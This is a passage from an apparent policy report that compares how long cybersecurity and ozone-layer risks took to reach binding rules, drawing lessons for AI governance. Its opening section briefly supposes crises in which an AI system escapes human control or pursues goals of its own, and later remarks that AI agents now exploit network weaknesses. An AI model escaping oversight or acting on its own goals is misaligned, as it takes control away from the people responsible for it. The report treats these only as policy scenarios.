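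ChatGPT alarmed people, but it was also useful and popular, which may explain why the attention it drew did not lead to stricter limits. The comet collision had no commercial value, so nobody had a reason to want more collisions. A demonstration of AI's power also shows governments what they could lose by falling behind.

### Whether a disaster would bring good policy

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, argue that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as cascading AI failures freezing a financial system or an AI system escaping human control. They think a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. They do not want a crisis, and they accept that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance".

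COVID-19 illustrates that last point. DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven laws that Congress passed in response between March and August 2020. The largest provided about $2 trillion for the economy, and Congress amended its loan programme for small businesses after owners complained about the terms. But none of the eleven laws aimed to prevent another pandemic. They show what governments do first in an emergency, but six months is too short to judge what governments eventually learned.

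Governments can also respond to one danger at the expense of another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States reorganised much of its emergency management around terrorism. The Scholars Strategy Network summary links this shift to the loss of disaster management capacity that Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals, governments might tighten computer security and do nothing about AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

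People might also disagree about what caused an AI disaster. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor. But if several companies' AI systems contributed to a market crash, the developers and the banks using the systems might blame each other, and both might suspect an attack. Each explanation would involve a different agency and a different law.

To prepare for a crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and giving the safety institutes formal emergency powers. The history of Chernobyl supports this advice but also suggests a limitation. In 1986, experts had guidelines ready on notification and assistance, and governments adopted treaties on those two subjects. If the only AI proposal ready when a disaster strikes is a system for reporting incidents, governments may adopt that and postpone the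 harder question of which systems companies may build.

Advocates may also be wrong to wait for one major event. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on flooding which found that a single event rarely opens a policy window, and that communities more often change their policies as they and their neighbours accumulate experience. Smaller incidents, such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, may therefore matter more together than individually. Cybersecurity has followed that pattern since 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet.

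## How cybersecurity moved from warnings to binding rules

Experts warned about insecure computer networks two decades before the Morris worm. The US Department of Defense began studying the problem within months of one early public warning. Yet in November 2026, most American companies that run essential services still had no general duty to report computer break-ins to the federal cybersecurity agency.

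### Willis Ware and the Pentagon task force

Early computers usually ran one job at a time in a room that the owner could lock. By the mid-1960s, organisations were buying machines that many people could use at once from distant terminals. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, described how secrets could leak from these machines. An outsider could tap the telephone line, a maintenance engineer could disable a safeguard, and a skilled user could alter the software to gain hidden access. Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, had no count of such break-ins and assumed that the problem existed "at least in principle if not in fact".

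Ware was more worried about businesses than about the armed forces. Military users worked under strict rules, and a security officer was responsible for enforcing them. A company sharing a computer with other companies had no such authority, and might have to take the manufacturer's word that the software was safe. Ware expected each owner to pay only for protection "against the threat as he sees it", and thought existing laws might be inadequate.

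Ware wrote this paper for an open computer conference in Atlantic City, not as the secret memo that the journalist Fred Kaplan described in The Long + Short's *Going dark*. It therefore counts as a public warning. That June, a Pentagon official asked for a task force on the subject, partly because defence contractors wanted guidance. By October the task force existed, with Ware as chairman.

*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a report by a Defense Science Board task force, distinguished two kinds of system. Engineers could adequately protect a "closed" system, in which every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not an "open" one, which uncleared people could reach from unguarded terminals. The internet later became an open system in this sense. The task force wanted to persuade designers to build in security controls "before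 the fact".

The Pentagon classified the report as confidential because officials feared that readers would treat it as government policy, though it conceded that an expert could find everything in it in a good technical library. In a note introducing an online copy of *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) recalled that the report stayed classified for nine years. He still credited it with launching computer security within the department. But the task force had wanted the computer industry to read it, and the industry was designing its next systems during those years.

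Ware was also unsure how far the law should reach. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) argued that the government might have to regulate files on individuals, and that safeguards should come before such files spread. *Computer Privacy and Computer Security* (Ware, 1974) proposed a broad law for the public sector only, leaving Congress to deal with private companies as problems came to light. The Privacy Act of 1974 likewise required federal agencies to safeguard their records on individuals but did not cover most businesses.

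### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Reagan described the plot to advisers and members of Congress the following Wednesday, and asked the country's most senior general whether such a thing could happen. The general returned a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months later, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of telecommunications and computers.

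Kaplan based this account on interviews with participants and on documents from Reagan's presidential library, so there is little reason to doubt that the conversation took place. It is less certain that the conversation caused the directive. The CIA has released a White House draft from September 1983, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a covering note from a CIA official. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the group first met on 29 August. The note does not mention the film or the president's question.

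The note does say that adding computers to the draft significantly changed its scope. The change came less than three months after Reagan asked his question, which fits Kaplan's story. A simpler explanation also fits. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had written the draft and stood to gain authority from it. Officials were also concerned before 1983. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a still earlier presidential directive that ordered a plan to protect private telecommunications.

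Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, is the best-known witness against its influence. He says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that films did not change the president's views, but he was talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, so his account is weaker evidence on cybersecurity than it first appears. Most plausibly, the film got the president's attention and helped officials who already wanted a stronger policy. One of them, Donald Latham, was a friend of Ware's and drafted both the general's answer and the directive. Ware had also advised the screenwriters, assuring them that officers who worked from home did leave such connections open.

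Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. The drafts were more modest, and a later one, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, made the security standards legally binding only on federal agencies and said the government would encourage companies to adopt them. The signed text, *NSDD 145*, likewise called for an "appropriate partnership between government and the private sector". Even this alarmed Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers. He won passage of the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the Commerce Department the job of setting standards for civilian agencies.

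### The computer crime law and the Morris worm

The film's effect on Congress is easier to document. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees showed clips from it at hearings on computer crime. Legislators could also discuss a real case, since in the summer of 1983 the FBI had identified a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress passed a narrow law against computer intrusion in 1984 and broadened it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Both laws punished intruders but did not require owners to protect their computers.

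On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common network software. When it reached a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris feared that administrators would block the program by faking a running copy, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when it detected one. This happened so often that copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the program infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

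Morris became the first person convicted by a jury under the 1986 act. The worm's more lasting result was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, where anyone could report an incident and get help. The Pentagon's research agency funded it within weeks of the outbreak. Administrators had struggled to share repairs, partly because many had disconnected from the network they would have used.

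CERT relied on voluntary reports and could not order repairs. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council study for the same Pentagon agency, recommended a national repository of incident data to give people evidence when deciding how much to spend on security. CERT's count of incidents rose from six in 1988 to 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the figure because automated attacks had become so common that the number meant very little. The country lost this indicator just as criminals were learning to make serious money from intrusions.

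### The 1998 directive

During the 1990s, electricity companies, banks and railways began to run their operations over computer networks, and officials worried that an attacker could disable several at once. President Bill Clinton appointed a commission on the subject in 1996. The following year the Pentagon ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, in which an NSA team broke into military networks with widely available tools. History News Network's *1990s US Cyber Exercise Included Mock Terror Strikes and Hostage Simulations* reports that the organisers also staged raids and hostage seizures. The exercise was classified, so it could alarm only officials.

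In May 1998, 31 years after Ware's paper, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a five-year goal for protecting critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a country cannot do without. The directive assigned a federal agency to each sector and encouraged companies to set up centres for sharing information about attacks. It reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market", and there was still no general rule for the companies that owned most of the equipment.

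### Why the measures stayed voluntary

Because the infrastructure was largely private, the government needed either the owners' cooperation or a new law to compel them. Some sectors that already had regulators did get binding rules. From the early 2000s, banks and hospitals had to protect customers' and patients' data, and from 2008, large electricity companies had to meet security standards. Water companies and most manufacturers had no comparable cybersecurity regulator.

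Owners also had too little reason to act by themselves, because other people would bear most of the cost of a failure. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million and everyone else $190 million. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $1 million a year. The expected yearly savings are

for the company: 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000

for everyone: 0.02 × $200 million = $4 million.

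The safeguard's value to society is four times its price, but the company would lose $800,000 a year by buying it. Ware described the company's side of this calculation in 1967, when he wrote that owners would weigh the cost of protecting information against its value to themselves.

Nobody could have estimated these numbers for a real company with much confidence, because victims usually kept quiet. A company that admitted a breach risked lawsuits and lost customers, while its competitors might be hiding worse breaches. Starting in 2003, California required companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost, and every other state eventually did the same. But companies could still hide an attack that stopped a factory without exposing personal data.

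Authority over cybersecurity was also divided. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) traces a long conflict between the Defense and Commerce departments over who should control communications security. The 1987 act settled part of that conflict. According to *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), military leaders argued throughout the 1990s and early 2000s that computer network operations were a kind of warfighting. Their argument raised the status of some military specialists, but it did not help determine which agency should supervise companies such as water utilities.

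In 2012 senators proposed mandatory security standards for critical infrastructure. Business groups, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that companies would spend money satisfying inspectors while attackers changed their methods. The sponsors made the standards voluntary to win votes, and the bill still failed. The business groups' objection has some force because a detailed technical rule can go out of date within a few years, but it applies much less to a duty to report attacks.

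### Colonial Pipeline and the reporting law

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found that criminals had locked its office computers and were demanding a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and did not restart it for five days. Drivers queued for petrol and many filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid the attackers about $4.4 million. They had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password that had already leaked. In 1967 Ware had warned that using a password repeatedly might be unwise.

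Three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered major pipeline companies to report incidents within 12 hours. It could act this quickly because it had held authority over pipeline security since 2001, although it had issued only guidelines before the attack. The reports went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had created in 2018.

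Congress took longer to pass a law for other sectors. A commission it had set up recommended mandatory incident reporting in March 2020, so a proposal already existed when Colonial was attacked. The case for it grew stronger that December, when the security company FireEye disclosed that spies had hidden malicious code in an update to software made by SolarWinds, which many federal agencies used. FireEye had no general duty to tell the government. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) cites the Colonial and SolarWinds attacks as reasons for the law, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it seem more urgent. President Joe Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022.

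Before the law's reporting requirements could apply, CISA had to write a rule specifying which companies and incidents they would cover. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November. Once the rule takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

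Much of the delay came from disputes over how many companies the rule should cover and how far it should duplicate other agencies' requirements. Many companies asked CISA to narrow its coverage and match the existing rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a government panel, explains that one attack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the national cyber director said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. But more rules are coming. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, describes a separate 72-hour reporting requirement for companies that hold sensitive government information.

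### The European Union's directives

The European Union imposed general duties much earlier. The European Commission argued in 2013 that voluntary cooperation had left member states unevenly protected. In 2016 the EU adopted the Network and Information Security Directive, which required operators in energy, transport, banking, health and several other sectors to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Member states had until May 2018 to write these duties into national law.

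Private ownership alone can't explain why the United States waited, because many European operators were private too. Unlike American regulators, the Commission could define uneven security as an obstacle to trade within the single market, where the EU already had broad power to legislate.

The first directive let each country decide which operators it covered, and Finland identified more than 10,000 while some countries named a few dozen. A second directive, adopted in December 2022, replaced most of this discretion with a general test of sector and size. Covered organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The most important ones risk fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

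Governments were slow to carry out this directive too, and most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law. The EU still had binding duties in force years before the United States, but that does not show that European companies were safer. Companies hid many attacks before reporting became compulsory, so no reliable earlier figure exists for comparison.

### What each incident left behind

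Most of the large American incidents left behind institutions or practices that officials could use the next time. The Morris worm led to the creation of CERT, which showed that victims would share technical details with an organisation they trusted. The sector centres of 1998 extended the practice to industries where competitors had kept such details to themselves. In 2021, TSA could send pipeline companies' reports to CISA, which was already collecting voluntary ones. The pattern also appears outside the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world, strengthened national cyber authorities. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre seven months before the attack.

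Reporting may matter most because it lets officials see patterns across attacks. Fifty reports of passwords stolen by the same method reveal a campaign and may justify a rule that requires a second proof of identity. A single theft would look like one company's carelessness. Mascellino notes that CISA redesigned its reporting form in November 2026 to link attacks that would otherwise look separate.

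Institutions sped up responses but did not guarantee them. TSA had authority over pipelines for almost twenty years before it issued a binding order on cybersecurity, and it did so only after petrol ran short. The voluntary bodies may even have delayed regulation by giving its opponents a working alternative to point to, although we can't know how the 1990s would have gone without CERT.

### Rules that arrive after the design

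By the time governments regulated cybersecurity, billions of devices depended on network software written for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted each other. The basic email protocol, for example, let a sender claim any address. Engineers later added ways to check the address, but every mail provider had to adopt them while still accepting messages from providers that had not. Late rules likewise tend to make operators patch and monitor their systems and report incidents, because ordering everyone to replace the underlying design would be far too expensive. Attackers, who now include AI agents, still exploit the weaknesses that remain.

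*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of the internet to argue that early design choices constrain later policy, so AI policymakers should assess risks early. The 1970 task force would have agreed, but its report also gives a good reason for caution about strict early rules. At the time, Pentagon policy prohibited running shared computer systems, and one of the task force's most urgent recommendations was to relax that ban so that engineers could learn to secure such systems by running them. Since nobody knew how to secure an open network, a strict rule in 1970 might have prevented the internet or sent its development abroad. A duty to report break-ins would not have required that knowledge, and it would have started producing evidence while designers could still use it.

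### The four dates

| Date | United States |
|---|---|
| First credible expert warning | 1967: Ware's conference paper |
| First official assessment | 1967: the Pentagon task force begins work |
| First hearing or bill | Before April 1967: congressional hearings on privacy and large computer files, which Ware's paper mentions |
| First binding rule | 1974 for federal agencies' records on individuals; 1984 for intruders; no general reporting duty for critical infrastructure in force by November 2026 |

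The agenda lag was about six months if measured to the creation of the task force, and zero if the earlier privacy hearings count. The rule lag was seven years for rules on federal agencies and 17 for rules on intruders. For a general duty on companies that run critical infrastructure to report attacks, the lag had reached 59 years by November 2026, including more than four years since Congress passed the law.

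## Why ozone depletion produced a treaty within thirteen years

In June 1974 two chemists warned that a family of widely used gases could destroy part of the ozone layer. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main ones. When they signed the treaty, scientists had not yet established what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the most important substitutes for the gases were years from the market. This timing weakens two explanations common in popular accounts, that the discovery of the hole forced governments to act and that the chemical industry already had substitutes to sell.

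### The chemistry and the first warning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that don't burn, corrode metal or poison people. Those qualities made them useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam packaging. CFCs are also so stable that they last for decades, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

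Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops and marine life, so a thinner ozone layer lets more of it reach the ground.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out how CFCs would destroy ozone after the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Lovelock had assumed they were harmless, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Molina and Rowland's paper got little publicity until they presented the work at a large chemistry conference that September.

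### The spray-can ban and the stalled years

American campaigners and legislators started with the spray can, then the largest use of CFCs and the easiest to give up. A House subcommittee held hearings in December 1974. The next year a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, confirmed the danger. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

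Companies that sold spray cans moved faster than Congress. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy, describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs and other large consumer brands followed. Demand was already falling when federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada and Sweden also banned them, but the large European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays.

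Progress then stopped for several years. Public interest declined once the sprays were gone, much as it did after the partial bans on farm antibiotics. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed regulating other uses of CFCs, but producers and users formed a lobby to oppose this, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in further rules.

The scientific case also seemed to weaken. In 1979 the academy estimated that emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. A few years later, it lowered that estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. An industry paper of October 1981, in the archives of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), put the loss at about 6 percent, down from 10 percent a year earlier. The estimates changed because chemists had learned more about the reactions involved, but such large revisions made it easy to argue for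 waiting. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

UNEP opened talks on an ozone convention in 1982, but they soon deadlocked because two groups each proposed a rule they already followed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because their plants had spare capacity.

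The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits on CFCs. Governments promised to cooperate on research and, in a separate resolution, asked UNEP to start talks on a protocol that could include limits. By December 1986 only six to eight of the 28 signatories had ratified the convention, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987).

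### Whether the ozone hole forced governments to act

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their research station in early spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Many histories give the discovery much of the credit for the treaty. For example, IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes governments as "spurred on" by the discovery.

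The ozone hole can't have started the process, because governments had called for a protocol two months before Farman's paper appeared, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. They also finished negotiating before anyone had proved what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. He had some reason to stress this point, since a treaty reflects better on its negotiators if it came from foresight rather than panic.

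But documents from 1987 support him. A cabinet briefing in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) describes the cause of the hole as "not established". Elsewhere, dozens of ground stations showed no trend in ozone, while satellites and a smaller set of stations showed a marked decline. The briefing lists CFCs as one possible cause of that decline, along with a volcanic eruption, changes in the Sun and faulty satellite sensors.

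The ozone hole probably affected the public more than it affected the negotiators' scientific case. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a "hole" frightened people as a gradual decline could not. It may also have influenced DuPont. In a 1986 newsletter, Montague reported that a DuPont spokesman had cited the loss of ozone over the South Pole as one reason for the company's new support for limits. However, DuPont's formal statement that September didn't mention Antarctica, and cited measurements that showed no lasting change in ozone worldwide. The hole's most likely effect was to revive public attention and put more pressure on talks that governments had already agreed to hold.

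### What DuPont had, and when

DuPont's statements contradict the common claim that the company had already developed profitable alternatives to CFCs when scientists discovered the ozone hole. The Option Space, a blog that has drawn lessons from the ozone treaty for AI policy, repeats this claim.

| Date | DuPont's position | State of the main substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Opposed further regulation | Several promising chemicals identified, but research about to stop |
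| September 1986 | Supported a worldwide limit on emissions | Roughly five years from large-scale production, if customers had a reason to switch |
| May 1987 | Supported a limit, but saw no scientific case for immediate cuts | Five to six years from the market, at two to five times the price of CFCs |
| March 1988 | Promised to stop making CFCs as substitutes became available | Key refrigerants at least five years away, with toxicity tests unfinished |

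DuPont knew which chemicals might replace CFCs but had not developed them into products. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme only in 1986. DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. The compound still had to pass safety tests in March 1988, when a DuPont manager told the Los Angeles Times that another promising chemical, a solvent for electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

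DuPont's later timetable suggests that it had not made the secret breakthrough European producers suspected. In 1989 it announced that it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, close to the five years it had estimated in 1986.

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, compared patents and scientific papers on possible CFC substitutes with those on chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Dugoua found that almost all the research and innovation on substitutes followed the 1987 treaty, which suggests that the substitutes were not ready before it. Patents can miss work that companies keep secret, but these results agree with what DuPont said publicly.

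The company had commercial reasons to support a limit before it had a substitute to sell. After the spray-can ban, American producers had too many factories and couldn't raise prices. The substitutes would be harder to make, so a few large companies could expect less competition and higher profits. But customers would not pay several times more for a new refrigerant while the old one was still freely available. In early 1987, an expert panel convened by the EPA also concluded that the lack of a market was delaying the substitutes more than any technical problem, according to draft testimony in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers.

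DuPont also expected strict American rules if the talks failed. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to decide whether CFCs needed further regulation. The Clean Air Act made regulation likely, because since 1977 it had let the EPA act on a reasonable expectation of harm, without proof. A treaty would bind DuPont's European competitors too.

The first cuts did not require new chemicals. The EPA's consultants studied 81 uses of CFCs and related gases and identified more than 600 ways to reduce them. The agency estimated in draft testimony that users could cut consumption by up to 30 percent at a cost of about 15 cents a kilogram. For example, they could recycle coolant when servicing large air conditioners or replace foam food packaging with paper. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained some cheap, immediate measures and a credible plan for the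 rest.

### How shared assessments narrowed the dispute

Governments had been pooling their research for years without agreeing on policy. A UNEP committee on the ozone layer first met in 1977. Its *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impacts* (November 1979) drew on reports from several countries, but governments later deadlocked over the Vienna Convention anyway.

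A much larger assessment began in 1984. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages. Its sponsors included US agencies, UNEP, a German ministry and the European Commission, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. Industry also paid for some of the underlying science. Benedick recalled that when the British government stopped funding the Antarctic ozone research in 1985, American chemical manufacturers replaced the money.

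This work influenced DuPont. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began calculating the effects of growing CFC production, using models and assumptions similar to those of the international assessment. Production was rising again by several percent a year, according to the manufacturers' own figures. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their conclusion, and that September the company publicly supported a worldwide limit. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the critical moment of the controversy, though they add that Steed also thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted.

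In 1987 UNEP brought modellers together to compare the effects of different limits. According to the White House briefing, all the models predicted similar ozone losses for the same emissions. A government could therefore no longer support its position just by choosing the most convenient model. The models were still inaccurate at high altitudes, where measured ozone exceeded the modelled amount by as much as 30 to 50 percent.

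Haas gives most of the credit to an expert community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He concluded from more than 35 interviews and UNEP and State Department files that its members changed the positions of the United States and DuPont, which put pressure on other governments and companies. His account fits the events of 1986 well, but European negotiators had access to the same assessments and still wanted much smaller cuts than the Americans did. The assessments narrowed the dispute over what emissions would do, but governments still had to bargain over how much to reduce them.

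### Agreeing before the science was settled

Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986. Wirth (1986), speaking for European and American environmental groups, asked governments to cut emissions to nearly zero over a decade. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, with regular scientific reviews. The European Community supported a cut of about 20 percent. Company executives often served on its delegations, and Benedick recalled finding an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

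In a draft from April 1987, the chairman tried to combine these positions. It included a freeze within two years of the treaty taking effect and a 20 percent cut two years later. It also offered two options for a further 30 percent cut. Under the first, the cut would happen in the sixth year only if a majority of members voted for it. Under the second, it would happen in the eighth year unless two-thirds voted against it. The EPA's draft testimony favoured the second option because companies would have more reason to invest in substitutes if they could count on the cut.

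Some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position that spring and nearly succeeded. According to Benedick, they suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The president's Council of Economic Advisers disagreed. Using EPA estimates, it calculated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. These figures relied on uncertain models and assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, but even if they overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits would still have been about ten times the costs. Reagan eventually chose strong controls.

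The protocol governments adopted on 16 September 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. Members had to freeze their use of the CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. The last cut would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. Developing countries that used little of these gases could delay their obligations for ten years, and members had to restrict trade with countries that didn't join.

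Expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. Members could then change the size and timing of the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided the countries in favour accounted for at least half of members' total consumption. These changes would bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each country could accept or reject.

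This design let governments sign while they still disagreed about the science. Those that doubted the danger could accept a modest first cut in the hope that the reviews would make later ones unnecessary, while those that feared the worst could expect the reviews to justify more. The voting rule also prevented a single reluctant member from blocking tighter limits, as one can in the talks on autonomous weapons. Evidence soon suggested that the danger was greater than expected, so nobody knows how well the treaty would have worked if it had turned out to be smaller.

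Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced preliminary results from flights over Antarctica that linked the hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible for the hole and reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, which the models had not predicted. Earlier that month, DuPont's chairman had refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

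The protocol took effect in January 1989, and panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics completed their first reports that year. According to UNEP's *Final Report* of a meeting on their findings, the agency's director thought the panels' most important conclusion was that the protocol needed strengthening. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

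Tighter limits were easier to accept because companies were finding alternatives faster than expected. Some electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent. Falkner argues that such decisions by companies influenced how quickly governments tightened the treaty.

Members eventually expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. HFCs, which replaced some of these chemicals, don't destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce them too. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere were still declining and that the ozone layer was recovering.

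### Features that other risks may lack

Fewer than six large companies dominated the CFC business, so a few investment decisions could change the whole market. The companies best able to develop substitutes also stood to profit from them. Users had to pay more, but the cost was spread over many industries, and CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator or a car.

The cause was also unusually easy to measure. CFCs do not occur naturally, manufacturers recorded how much they produced, and scientists could detect the gases and their breakdown products in the air. The dispute was mostly about how much damage CFCs would do rather than where they came from.

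Finally, people already understood and feared skin cancer. The United States had more than 400,000 cases a year, and doctors had removed a skin cancer from Reagan's nose in 1985. But according to the White House briefing, developing countries were likely to give the cancer risk less weight because darker skin offers more protection, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem". That helps explain why those countries wanted financial help before they would give up CFCs.

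Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would face less favourable conditions, because the costs of cutting emissions would fall heavily on particular industries. Since all these advantages were present at once, the ozone case can't show which of them a treaty needs.

### The four dates

| Date | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| First credible expert warning | 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | 1974: the same paper |
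| First official assessment | 1975: federal task force | 1977: UNEP's ozone committee first meets |
| First hearing or bill | 1974: House hearing | 1982: UNEP opens talks on a convention, the nearest equivalent |
| First binding rule | 1978: ban on most CFC sprays | 1987: Montreal Protocol, in force from January 1989 |

The agenda lag was about six months in the United States and three years worldwide. The American rule lag was four years, although the 1978 ban did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents. The worldwide rule lag was thirteen years to the signing of the protocol and fourteen and a half to the date it took effect.

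## What keeps a recognised risk off the agenda

Governments adopted the ozone treaty despite organised opposition, but opponents of new rules are often more successful. Sometimes they keep a subject from being discussed. More often they accept that there may be a problem but ask for better proof, or argue that something else is more urgent or that new rules would help a foreign rival. The American debate over AI includes all of these tactics, and since 2025 it has centred on whether Congress should override state AI laws.

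### The power to prevent discussion

In the 1950s many political scientists measured power by studying open disputes and recording who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that this method overlooks complaints that never become disputes. They argued that people also have power if they can shape rules, customs and values to keep issues that threaten them off officials' agenda. In their example, a professor privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. A researcher who read the minutes might conclude that everyone was content.

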